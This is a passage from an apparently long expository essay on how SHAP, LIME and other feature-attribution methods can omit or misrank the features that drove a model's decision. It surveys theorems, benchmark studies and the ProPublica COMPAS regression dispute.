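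The feature the model uses also loses half its credit, and it can lose much more. If ten fields always have the same value and the model uses only one, conditional removal gives each a Shapley value of 0.05. Anyone who ignores features with Shapley values below 0.1 would then ignore the only field that affects the output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them with the other kind of removal, assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because the approximation was the right definition. They point out that conditional removal satisfies the zero axiom, since learning about the letter changes v. But v can then change even when the model ignores the feature, so a nonzero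 value no longer shows that the model uses it. They report that SHAP's developers have since changed the version for tree models accordingly.

They also compared the two definitions on linear models, first in 1,000 simulated runs per setting and then on a dataset of smartphone sensor readings. Population-based values came closer to each feature's true contribution. But like the earlier loan test, this one is close to circular, because they defined the true contribution by the formula for weighted sums above, which is what population-based removal calculates.

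Conditional values have the advantage of using only combinations of features that occur, which Sarpong and Commey describe as staying on the data manifold. They note that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent. Conditional values suit an observer who sees only some of the facts, but someone deciding whether the model needs a field should use the other definition, at least if the model's responses to unrealistic combinations can be trusted.

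In 2020, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues made a broader criticism of using Shapley values to measure importance. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), Kumar's work includes simple models whose exact SHAP values conflict with human intuition. Untrained readers may therefore misread SHAP charts. These examples are weaker evidence that the values are wrong, because people's intuitions about how to assign credit also differ.

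When features are correlated, whether one of them gets a small Shapley value can depend on which model the lender happened to train. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that no ranking of highly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, one model might rely on the default and another, equally accurate, on the letter. A faithful ranking would put the default first for one model and the letter first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way to be both faithful and stable is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. This matters to scientists who interpret a ranking as a fact about the world, but an applicant only needs the ranking to be right about the model used on her application.

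### Irrelevant features with long bars

The strongest argument against Shapley values uses the earlier test that counts a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to no sufficient reason. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) assume that features take only yes/no values and that every combination is equally likely. They calculate the Shapley values exactly, so there is no estimation error.

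The smallest example has three features. It could represent a lending rule that denies homeowners who have mortgage arrears on file and renters who have rent arrears on file. Two homeowners apply. Both have rent arrears from years ago, but only the second has mortgage arrears.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | approve (0) | deny (1) |
| Value of owning a home | −0.25 | 0 |
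| Value of her mortgage record | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| Value of her rent record | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The lender never considers a homeowner's rent record, so the record is irrelevant for the first applicant. Its Shapley value is still 0.125, because the formula includes orders in which the rent record comes before home ownership. In those orders, half of the imagined applicants are renters when the rent record is added, and rent arrears lead to a denial for renters.

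For the second applicant, home ownership has a Shapley value of zero, although home ownership and mortgage arrears together are a sufficient reason for the denial. Adding home ownership to her mortgage record raises v from 0.75 to 1, but adding it to her rent record lowers v from 0.75 to 0.5, and the two changes cancel out.

Huang and Marques-Silva count that zero as misleading. Whether it leads to a bad omission depends on what else the chart leaves out. If the chart drops only home ownership, it still includes both kinds of arrears, which together guarantee a denial whether the applicant owns or rents, so it passes Sullivan's elimination rule. If it also drops her rent record because 0.125 is small, it fails the rule, because mortgage arrears alone wouldn't lead the lender to deny a renter with a clean rent record.

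An irrelevant feature can even have the longest bar. In one of their examples with four features, the irrelevant feature gets −0.172 and the three relevant ones get 0.120 each. The irrelevant feature is absent from this case, but its presence would force an output of 1 by itself. Bankruptcy would be such a feature in a model that denies every bankrupt applicant. An applicant who isn't bankrupt may still be denied for other reasons, and then her lack of a bankruptcy makes no difference. It still gets a long negative bar because, before her other features are considered, not being bankrupt makes denial less likely than average. The bar is accurate as a description of averages, but a chart with only the longest bar would show her bankruptcy, which played no part in her denial, and leave out the features that did.

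Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible rules for four yes/no features. In 61.7 percent of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one by Shapley value in at least one case. Only about 10 percent of all cases had this problem. The share of rules is higher because each rule has 16 cases and one is enough to count it. Most of the rules are also arbitrary patterns that a trained model is unlikely to learn.

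Their tests on trained models are more informative. They trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes/no features and calculated exact Shapley values for every possible case. The share of cases in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3.1 to 59.4 percent, and it exceeded half for three of the trees. No relevant feature had a value of exactly zero. On these trees, a reader could therefore have safely dropped features with values of exactly zero, but not features with small values. In one case with nine features, a chart of the top three would have shown two irrelevant features and only one of the seven relevant ones.

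The SHAP software adds its own errors. It reproduced the exact order of the features in only 3.5 percent of the 3,200 cases. This is a strict standard, because ten features form 45 pairs and one reversed pair counts as a failure. But in about 70 percent of cases, more than four pairs were in the wrong order.

### What the values reveal about nearby changes

Relevance is a demanding standard because it depends on every combination of the other features. A less demanding question is whether the output would change if one feature moved a little. Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) prove that Shapley values can fail to show this too.

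Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. The user picks two ways in which the output might respond as one feature moves within an interval around its actual value. The output might stay flat, for example, or it might rise. She then tries to tell from the attribution which of the two the model does. Sensitivity is the chance that she recognises a rise, and specificity is the chance that she recognises a flat output, both for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

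specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality with 0.5 for each, so the attribution is no better than guessing.

The proof shows that for any response within the interval and any attribution, some model has both. For example, when an applicant owes the average amount, debt has a Shapley value of zero whether the lender ignores debt or adds 0.01 for every $1,000 owed.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the reference data include values outside the interval. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to produce either response inside the interval while changing freely, in straight-line pieces, outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Weighted sums are too inflexible for the theorem to apply, and a user who knows how far a feature's value is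 from its average can usually work out its coefficient from the Shapley value.

The guarantee concerns the least favourable model, so SHAP could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions could identify the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's slope did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. Results were similar for moves of 1 to 50 percent, so the choice of interval doesn't explain SHAP's failure. The tests didn't include tree models, for which the results could differ.

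Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a trial's survival results. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either uses a criterion or doesn't. But the fraud filter shows that cancellation can also happen with on-off features. The researchers could test a criterion by removing it and repeating the analysis, both with and without the other criteria.

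For a model that anyone can query, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same direct approach. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n random changes to one feature will detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five queries have a 92 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 queries, because the queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features. The formula doesn't cover decision trees, because their outputs change in jumps.

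### Dropping a feature for everyone

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a whole dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. Taking absolute values prevents positive values for some people from cancelling negative values for others, but positive and negative effects can still cancel within one person's value. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real case and still affect the output.

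Their counterexample is a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. A smaller one can be built with the default and the letter. Half of all applicants have both and half have neither, and half of each group have a new account. The model gives everyone with an old account a score of 0.55. A new account raises the score to 0.65 if the applicant has both the default and the letter or neither, as every real applicant does. If the applicant has only one of them, a new account lowers the score to 0.05. The lender denies anyone above 0.60, so among real applicants it denies those with a new account and approves the rest.

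The account's Shapley value is nevertheless zero for every real applicant. When neither the default nor the letter is in the set, the software draws both from the same real person, so they agree and a new account adds 0.10. They also agree when both are in the set, so the account again adds 0.10. When only one is in the set, the other comes from a random person and disagrees half the time, so the average effect is midway between 0.10 and −0.50, or −0.20. Each of these three situations has a total weight of one third, and 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.

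The model's outputs for people who don't exist mask its dependence on the account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose including such people in the average. They calculate SHAP values after shuffling each column of the data separately. This keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features. In the lending example, the account's average absolute SHAP value rises from zero to 0.10.

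They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination in this extended data if and only if the model's output never depends on the feature there. This is a valid converse of the zero axiom, but it requires a zero for every combination, which one applicant's chart can't show.

For small averages, they prove a weaker result. Suppose a model with d features has outputs between 0 and 1, and one feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use this feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP values.

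The bound is loose. A function that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the theorem provides new information only if ε is below 0.0025. To guarantee a typical error of 0.05, ε would have to be below 0.000025. The error is also averaged over shuffled data, so it could be much larger for real people if they make up only a small part of that data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the shuffling step to people who already use SHAP to select features, but they don't recommend SHAP as the first choice for this.

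Even a tight bound would apply only to the model as a whole. A field can have a very small average and still decide one application in a thousand, so it can't be ignored when explaining those decisions.

### Can a different definition help?

One reply to these results is to keep Shapley's formula and change v. For example, v(S) could be 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. Adding an irrelevant feature would never change v, so it would get zero. A relevant feature would always get more than zero, because adding it would raise v for some S and never lower it. For the homeowner without mortgage arrears, home ownership and her mortgage record would get one half each, and her rent record would get zero. For the other homeowner, the value for home ownership would rise from zero to one sixth.

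Computing v is slow. To find it for a single set, the software has to check every combination of values for the features outside the set, which with twenty such features means about a million inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no general shortcut is likely to exist. For one broad class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be calculated quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for it. Calculating a redefined value that was zero for irrelevant features and no others would also decide relevance, so it would be at least as hard. The argument does not rule out fast methods for models such as decision trees, where deciding relevance is easier.

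Other proposals account for causal links among the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) counts a feature's total effect on the prediction and separates the direct part from the part that passes through other features. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, use only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. The default and the letter show how these methods differ, since defaults cause letters. Each pair in the table gives the default's value first and the letter's second.

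| Method | Model reads only the default | Model reads only the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the correlation | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Asymmetric, with conditional averages | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |

The causal method gives credit to a default that the model never reads, because preventing the default would have prevented the letter. That is useful to someone planning her finances. The asymmetric method gives zero to the letter even when the letter is the only field the model reads. An auditor who deleted the field because of that zero would break the model. Both methods also require knowing the causal order, and a mistake in that order would change the values.

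Defenders of Shapley values can also reply that the values were never meant to test whether a feature was necessary for a decision. The formula divides the gap between one output and the average output among the features, and it does so correctly even when a feature that made no difference to the decision gets a share. This reply answers the charge that the values are wrong, but it also removes the justification for dropping features with small values, because a feature with a small share of the gap can still have a large effect on the decision.

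## How accurate are these explanations when the right answer is known?

Researchers can show mathematically how a surrogate can drop a feature that mattered, but not how often this happens with models people actually train. To measure how often, they need to know what drove an output before they look at the explanation. They have learned this by explaining models simple enough to read, by rewriting an input to change only one thing, and by removing features and observing the output.

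The rate at which a surrogate agrees with the black box doesn't show whether it names the right features. If a lender approves 85 percent of its applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone will agree with it 85 percent of the time without using any features. Sullivan cites a 2019 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method came close to 85 percent agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. This counts against surrogates under her map rule, which requires a perfect match. But the result may be weak evidence about charts for single decisions, because Sullivan elsewhere lists the same study among works that explain a black box as a whole.

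### Models that people can read

In the original test of LIME, on product reviews, its explanations recovered over 90 percent of the words that simple logistic regressions and decision trees used. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a simpler "greedy" method that kept removing the word that contributed most until the prediction changed. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regressions, because changing one word at a time often didn't change a tree's prediction. This is the problem of backup causes in trained models, and LIME did better because it removes many words at once.

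Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether explanations leave out important words. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy, removed all the marked features from a review, and recorded whether the black box changed its prediction. A simulated reader, who saw only the explanation, removed the marked features from LIME's weighted sum and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. If LIME had dropped a marked feature whose removal changed the black box's prediction, the reader would wrongly trust that prediction.

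LIME beat every other method on both sets of reviews and for all four kinds of model, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. This is fairly good evidence that its short lists usually include the words that matter in product reviews. However, the score combines misplaced trust with misplaced distrust, so it doesn't show how often a dropped word was decisive. The greedy method was also at a disadvantage because it gives no weights, so its simulated reader distrusted any prediction with a marked word on the list.

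Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, ran a broader test on 40 public datasets. They explained three kinds of model whose outputs are sums, so that each feature's share can be read off directly. In a linear regression, the share is the feature's weight times its value. A logistic regression becomes a sum if its output is expressed as log odds:

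log(P / (1 − P)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where P is the predicted probability. The third model, naive Bayes, also becomes a sum in log odds. Each feature's share is the logarithm of how much more likely its value is in one class than in the other.

Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. They scored each explanation by its rank correlation with the right answer, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They expected accurate methods to average above about 0.7.

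| Model explained | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (20 datasets) | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression (20 datasets) | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes (the same 20 datasets) | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust these explanations for high-stakes classification. They argue that a method that fails on simple models is very unlikely to succeed on complex ones.

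The shape of the model can't account for the drop between the first two rows, however, because the methods were explaining log odds, which are a weighted sum just like the output of a linear regression. Categorical features, such as marital status or occupation, may be the cause. Six of the 20 classification datasets have none, and on those six the scores for logistic regression average 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. On the other 14, both methods average 0.01. LIME's lowest score in the first group is 0.695, and its highest in the second is 0.487.

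The way the study defines the right answer may explain much of this. Software usually splits a category such as marital status into yes/no columns, one for each status. The study's right answer is each column's weight times its value, which is zero for every "no". Suppose a lender adds 0.20 to the denial score of divorced applicants, and one applicant in five is divorced. For a married applicant, the right answer gives the "divorced" column zero. SHAP gives it −0.04, because not being divorced makes her score lower than average. Both figures are correct for their own reference values. But with many such columns, the right answer contains many tied zeros that SHAP puts in some order, which lowers the rank correlation. Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to large numbers of unimportant features.

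An example in the study's appendix shows why the choice of reference value matters when judging omissions. A logistic regression has two yes/no features, each with a weight of 0.422, and the case has the first feature but not the second. The study takes the right answer to be 0.422 for the first feature and zero for the second. Yet adding the second feature would change the log odds by as much as removing the first. Dropping the second feature would therefore count as correct in this study, but it would be a mistake for someone who wants to know what could have changed the output.

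Rescaling removes most of this problem for numerical features. Rahnama and colleagues normally shifted each one to average zero, which makes its weight times its value equal to its exact SHAP value in a weighted sum. Their results are therefore good evidence that LIME ranks numerical features roughly correctly in additive models, but weak evidence that it fails on categorical ones. Categorical features also don't explain every low score, since SHAP scored only 0.223, against LIME's 0.856, on Spambase, a set of emails with 58 numerical features and no categorical ones.

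The averages also don't show how much accuracy varied between people. For logistic regressions and naive Bayes models, the same method often explained some cases in a dataset accurately and others inaccurately. On Adult, a census dataset, LIME's explanations ranged from the highest possible accuracy to the lowest. At present, applicants get no warning when their chart is inaccurate. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP need some way to decline to explain a case.

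Sums are the easiest case for a linear surrogate. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) added interactions, using thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones. Its models were sums of known terms, some involving several features, so the right answer could still be calculated. For every method tested, the error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest error, often by several orders of magnitude. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for dependence among features, did worse than ordinary SHAP. This fits the earlier argument that SHAP should ignore such dependence when the aim is to learn which features the model uses.

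SHAP's advantage disappears when explanations are used to predict how changing a feature would affect the output. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a simulated user did this correctly 93 to almost 100 percent of the time with LIME, and 53 to 65 percent with SHAP. A feature can have a positive SHAP value even if increasing it would lower the output, so a method can accurately divide the score among features and still not reliably show what would change it.

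### Changing one thing in a restaurant review

Researchers can measure the effect of changing an input by making the change, even though they can't read the right answer off a large neural network. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect of the meal changed: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. In a simplified example, a diner praises the lobster and the decor, complains about a rude waiter, and gives four stars. A worker rewrites the review to call the lobster terrible, leaving the rest alone, and the rating falls to two stars.

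The result was a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each one, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99 percent of the edits, most of the labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The effect of a change on a model is then a subtraction:

effect = model's output for the rewritten review − model's output for the original

An explanation method predicts this effect without seeing the rewritten review, and its error is the average distance between prediction and result. The main experiments used BERT, an early language model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the number of stars. These are the average effects of changing an aspect from negative to positive:

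| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Food matters most to both diners and BERT, but service matters much more to BERT, so an accurate description of how diners rate restaurants would misrepresent how BERT does. The table also shows that even the lowest-ranked aspect can be important. An explanation limited to three aspects would leave out noise, which ranks last, although changing it moves BERT's rating by three quarters of a star on average.

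Abraham and colleagues compared several explanation methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the model's output for a rewritten review, the baseline finds a different, real review with the aspect labels the rewritten one should have and uses the model's output for that review. In the main test, no method beat this baseline at predicting either the direction or the size of the effects, which Abraham and colleagues describe as a starkly negative result for the field.

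Linear surrogates did better than that suggests. CEBaB didn't test LIME, but it did test S-Learner, which is based on the same idea and fits a logistic regression to predict the model's output from the four aspects. S-Learner was one of only two methods to match the baseline on any measure. Across four types of model, it was narrowly the best at predicting the direction of effects in most settings, although the baseline was better at predicting their size. ConceptSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, struggled to do better than random guesses about direction. But S-Learner had advantages that LIME lacks. People had already chosen four meaningful features for it, and it was given the aspect that would change and how it would change.

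The right answers in CEBaB are also less exact than those from simple models. The workers often had to rewrite much of the text, so an edit about the food could change the tone of the whole review. In 176 cases, two workers received the same review and instruction. The resulting ratings usually differed by no more than one star, but one star is larger than the average effect of a restaurant's noise level.

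*LIBERTy* (2026) tries to make such tests more exact. It changes one concept while keeping everything else behind a text fixed, and removes the randomness from the model's answers, so it can calculate the effect exactly. It also introduces order-faithfulness, a measure of whether an explanation ranks changes by their true effects. This is useful for studying omissions because the ranking determines what a short list leaves out. But as the noise example shows, an explanation can rank everything correctly and still leave out something that matters. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) also changes or removes concepts to measure their effects, but it tests the reasons language models give for their own answers rather than the output of surrogates.

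Changing one concept at a time also can't reveal backup causes, such as when bad food and bad service would each be enough on its own to earn a one-star rating.

### Removing features and watching the output

Rewriting thousands of texts by hand is expensive, so most tests delete features instead. A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with reference values and records how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the explanation is accurate. A preservation test keeps the top features and replaces all the others, so a small change is the better result. Researchers usually repeat the test with longer and longer lists of top features, plot the changes as a curve, and use the area under it as a score.

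ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text models by DeYoung and colleagues, uses the same pair of tests under different names:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the listed words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(listed words alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives its original prediction. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score but a sufficiency score close to zero.

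Only the sufficiency score measures what an explanation left out. For the applicant with 21 problems on her file, the five-feature chart listed the large problem and four of the twenty small ones. Removing those five lowers her score from 1.30 to 0.80, so comprehensiveness is 0.50 (using the score in place of a probability), which shows that the listed problems matter. But keeping only those five lowers the score from 1.30 to 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.80, and the chart omits most of what led to the denial.

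Rahnama and colleagues ran deletion and preservation tests on the same models for which they had right answers, so their study also shows how well these tests work. The logistic regression trained on breast cancer data is a useful example because that dataset has no categorical features to complicate the right answer.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the right answer (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.871 | 0.803 |
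| Deletion (higher is better) | 23.76 | 13.73 | 73.34 |
| Preservation (lower is better) | 11.20 | 26.94 | 5.04 |

LPI was the least accurate of the three methods, but it scored far better than the other two on both removal tests. For naive Bayes models on four datasets, all three methods got the same deletion score even though their accuracy differed.

A correct ranking can score worse on a deletion test than an incorrect one because effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose three features change a score by +0.30, −0.30 and +0.10. Removing the first two, which have the largest effects, leaves the score unchanged. Removing the first and third lowers it by 0.40, so the incorrect ranking does better on the test. This may not be what happened with the breast cancer data, but it shows that a better deletion score doesn't guarantee a better explanation. The conflicting rankings in *Navigating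 Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* suggest that this remains a problem in 2026.

The choice of reference value also causes problems. If the software replaces features with their averages, any feature that is already average will seem unimportant. Rahnama and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that was trained on data from the rule 2x₀ − x₁ and was right 98 percent of the time. In most cases, replacing x₁ with its average hardly changed the prediction, although the classifier used both features to separate the classes. Researchers also haven't agreed on which reference value to use or how large a change in output should count as a failure.

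Removing features can also produce inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. If a classifier's label for a photograph changes after the software greys out half of the image, a deletion test can't show whether the missing patches contained the evidence for the original label or the classifier responds oddly to grey patches.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. Retraining prevents accuracy from falling merely because the altered inputs differ from the training data. Rahnama and colleagues report that several methods designed for neural networks, including integrated gradients, did poorly on this test with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

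However, ROAR tests a retrained model, not the one that made the decision. Suppose a lender's model uses a past default and ignores the debt collector's letter that always accompanies one. An accurate explanation names the default. When ROAR removes the default and trains a new model, that model learns to use the letter instead and performs just as well. The test then suggests that the default was unimportant, even though the original model used it. ROAR can show whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, which helps someone choosing what data to collect, but it can't show why the original model rejected an applicant.

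### Which test matches the elimination rule?

Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured her elimination rule, but the sufficiency and preservation tests come close because they remove the features that the explanation leaves out. But they remove all of these features at once, while her rule covers every combination of them, and some failures appear only when some of the features are removed and the rest are kept.

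This can happen even with a plain weighted sum. Suppose a lender's denial score starts at 0.10. High debt adds 0.50, a new account adds 0.20 and a steady job subtracts 0.20. The lender denies anyone who scores above 0.50. An applicant with all three features scores 0.60. If her chart lists only the debt, removing the account and the job together leaves her score at 0.60, so the chart gets a perfect sufficiency score. But removing the account alone lowers her denial score to 0.40, and she gets the loan. The table compares this applicant with three from earlier sections.

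| Case | Features on the chart | Result of removing all the others | Can removing only some of the others change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, default and new account | debt and default | no change | no |
| Ten minor marks | six of the marks | decision changes | yes |
| Fraud filter, both features present | neither | no change | yes |
| Debt, new account and steady job | debt | no change | yes |

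A sufficiency test catches the second case but misses the third and fourth. It can reliably replace the full rule when all the discarded features push the output in the same direction and don't interact, because removing all of them then changes the output more than removing only some. If some push the other way, as the steady job does, a better test for a weighted sum is to remove only the discarded features that pushed towards the decision. Features that interact are harder to test, because the direction in which one pushes can depend on which others are present.

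Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues came closer to Sullivan's rule in 2021 with two tests based on counterfactual searches. The first checks whether the listed features are sufficient by holding them fixed and searching for changes to the other features that would reverse the decision. If it finds any, the listed features aren't sufficient. The second checks whether the listed features are necessary by changing only those features and seeing whether the decision can be reversed. They reported that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

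For yes/no features, their sufficiency test checks the same thing as the elimination rule. For numerical features it is stricter, because the search can try any value of a discarded feature instead of a single reference value. The search can miss reversals, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist. But if the altered case is realistic, a reversal is firm evidence that the list leaves out something that could have changed the decision.

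Testing the elimination rule exactly is practical for small models. If an explanation discards 16 features, the test takes 65,535 runs of the black box, one for each combination of those features. That is about four times the 15,000 runs that Ribeiro and colleagues used to explain a single review. With many more discarded features, the lender would have to test a random sample of combinations. If one combination in a hundred reverses the decision, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that does.

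LIME produces part of the required sample before it draws a chart, because some of its altered copies keep all the listed features and switch off a random selection of the others. If LIME makes 5,000 copies and each feature is switched off in half of them, about 156 copies will keep all five features on a five-bar chart. The software could count how many of those changed the decision and print the number under the bars, without running the black box again. For a table in which each feature has four equally likely ranges, only about five copies would qualify, so the lender would have to make more.

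## Have linear surrogates named the wrong features in sentencing and lending?

Outsiders can rarely check an explanation of a model that a court or lender uses, because they can't inspect the model. The best-known dispute over such an explanation concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists fitted a weighted sum to its scores and reported that black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. Rudin and two colleagues replied that, in fitting the weighted sum, the journalists had probably mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race.

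### ProPublica's regression

Northpointe sells COMPAS and keeps its calculations secret. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the software uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. The scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels those above 4 medium or high risk.

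ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 of these defendants. It predicts whether COMPAS gave someone a medium or high score instead of a low one:

log odds of a higher score = −1.526 + 0.477 (black) + 1.308 (under 25) − 1.356 (over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + 0.686 (reoffended within two years) + …

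The remaining terms cover sex, the seriousness of the charge and other racial groups. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other factors. For a separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77 percent.

The 45 percent figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend. The equation gives him a 17.9 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and 26.0 percent if he is black, which is 45 percent more. If he is under 25, the chances are 44.6 and 56.4 percent, a relative difference of only 27 percent. The weight on race is the same in both comparisons, but a given increase in log odds raises a chance by a smaller proportion when the chance starts higher.

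This regression is a linear surrogate for COMPAS, although it describes all the defendants at once instead of one case. Two of its features, race and whether the defendant later reoffended, were not inputs to COMPAS. Reoffending has a weight of 0.686, larger than the weight on race. A later crime can't have raised an earlier score, so this weight must reflect something else that the score and the later crime have in common. The weight on race could have arisen in the same way.

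### How an effect of age can look like an effect of race

Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violence score as a weighted sum in which each year of age counts the same. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested whether the Florida scores fit that description. They reasoned that people with no criminal record before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, because everything else that could raise the score is at its minimum. If the scores are plotted against age, the bottom edge of the cloud of points should therefore show the effect of age alone. Under the guide's equation that edge would be a straight line, but in the data it bends. These are their estimates for the violence score, before the software converts it to the scale of 1 to 10:

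| Age | Change in the raw score with each extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| Over 47.9 | −0.026 |

A year of age therefore affects the score about eight times as much for a teenager as for a 50-year-old. In a 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues said that ProPublica had wrongly assumed age has a linear effect. The published version corrects that claim, since ProPublica had sorted people into three age groups. The objection still applies, because the regression treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age, although the score changes fastest in that range.

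Black defendants in the Florida data tended to be younger than white defendants. For illustration, suppose the violence score depends only on age, as in the table. A 19-year-old then has a raw score of −2.08 and a 24-year-old has −2.79. Suppose also that three quarters of the black defendants under 25 are 19 and the rest are 24, while the proportions are reversed for white defendants. The average score is −2.26 for the black defendants and −2.62 for the white ones. A regression that includes age only as "under 25" can't attribute this gap of 0.36 to age, so it gives race a weight of 0.36. If it used each person's exact age and allowed for the bend, race would get a weight of zero.

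A straight line fitted to age has a similar problem. It can't follow the steep part of the curve, so it underestimates the scores of the very young. If more of the very young are black, the coefficient on race picks up some of that error. As in other cases of correlated features, weight shifts from one feature to another, but here it shifts because the line poorly describes the relationship between age and score, even though age and race are far from perfectly correlated.

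Race could get a weight through this mechanism without affecting the score, but the mechanism may not account for the whole weight that ProPublica found. To test whether it does, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score, then trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly. For the general reoffending score, the error fell from 0.573 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted decision trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

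The small fall in error could still reflect a weight on race that matters to individual defendants. If half of the defendants were black and race were unrelated to the other inputs, the linear model's improvement would correspond to an average gap of about 0.22 between the two groups. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the general score of someone aged between 33 and 50 takes almost seven years to fall by that much. As with the applicant who had 21 problems on her file, an overall measure of fit may barely reflect such a weight.

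A remaining gap would also not prove that race affects the score. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, which all feed into the general score. If answers to those items differ on average between black and white defendants, a regression without them will assign part of their effect to race.

Northpointe called ProPublica's regression models misspecified in its *Response to ProPublica*. ProPublica defended its regression in a technical reply, saying it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other variables. It maintained that black defendants tend to score higher than white defendants with similar characteristics, and that the other factors can't explain the difference.

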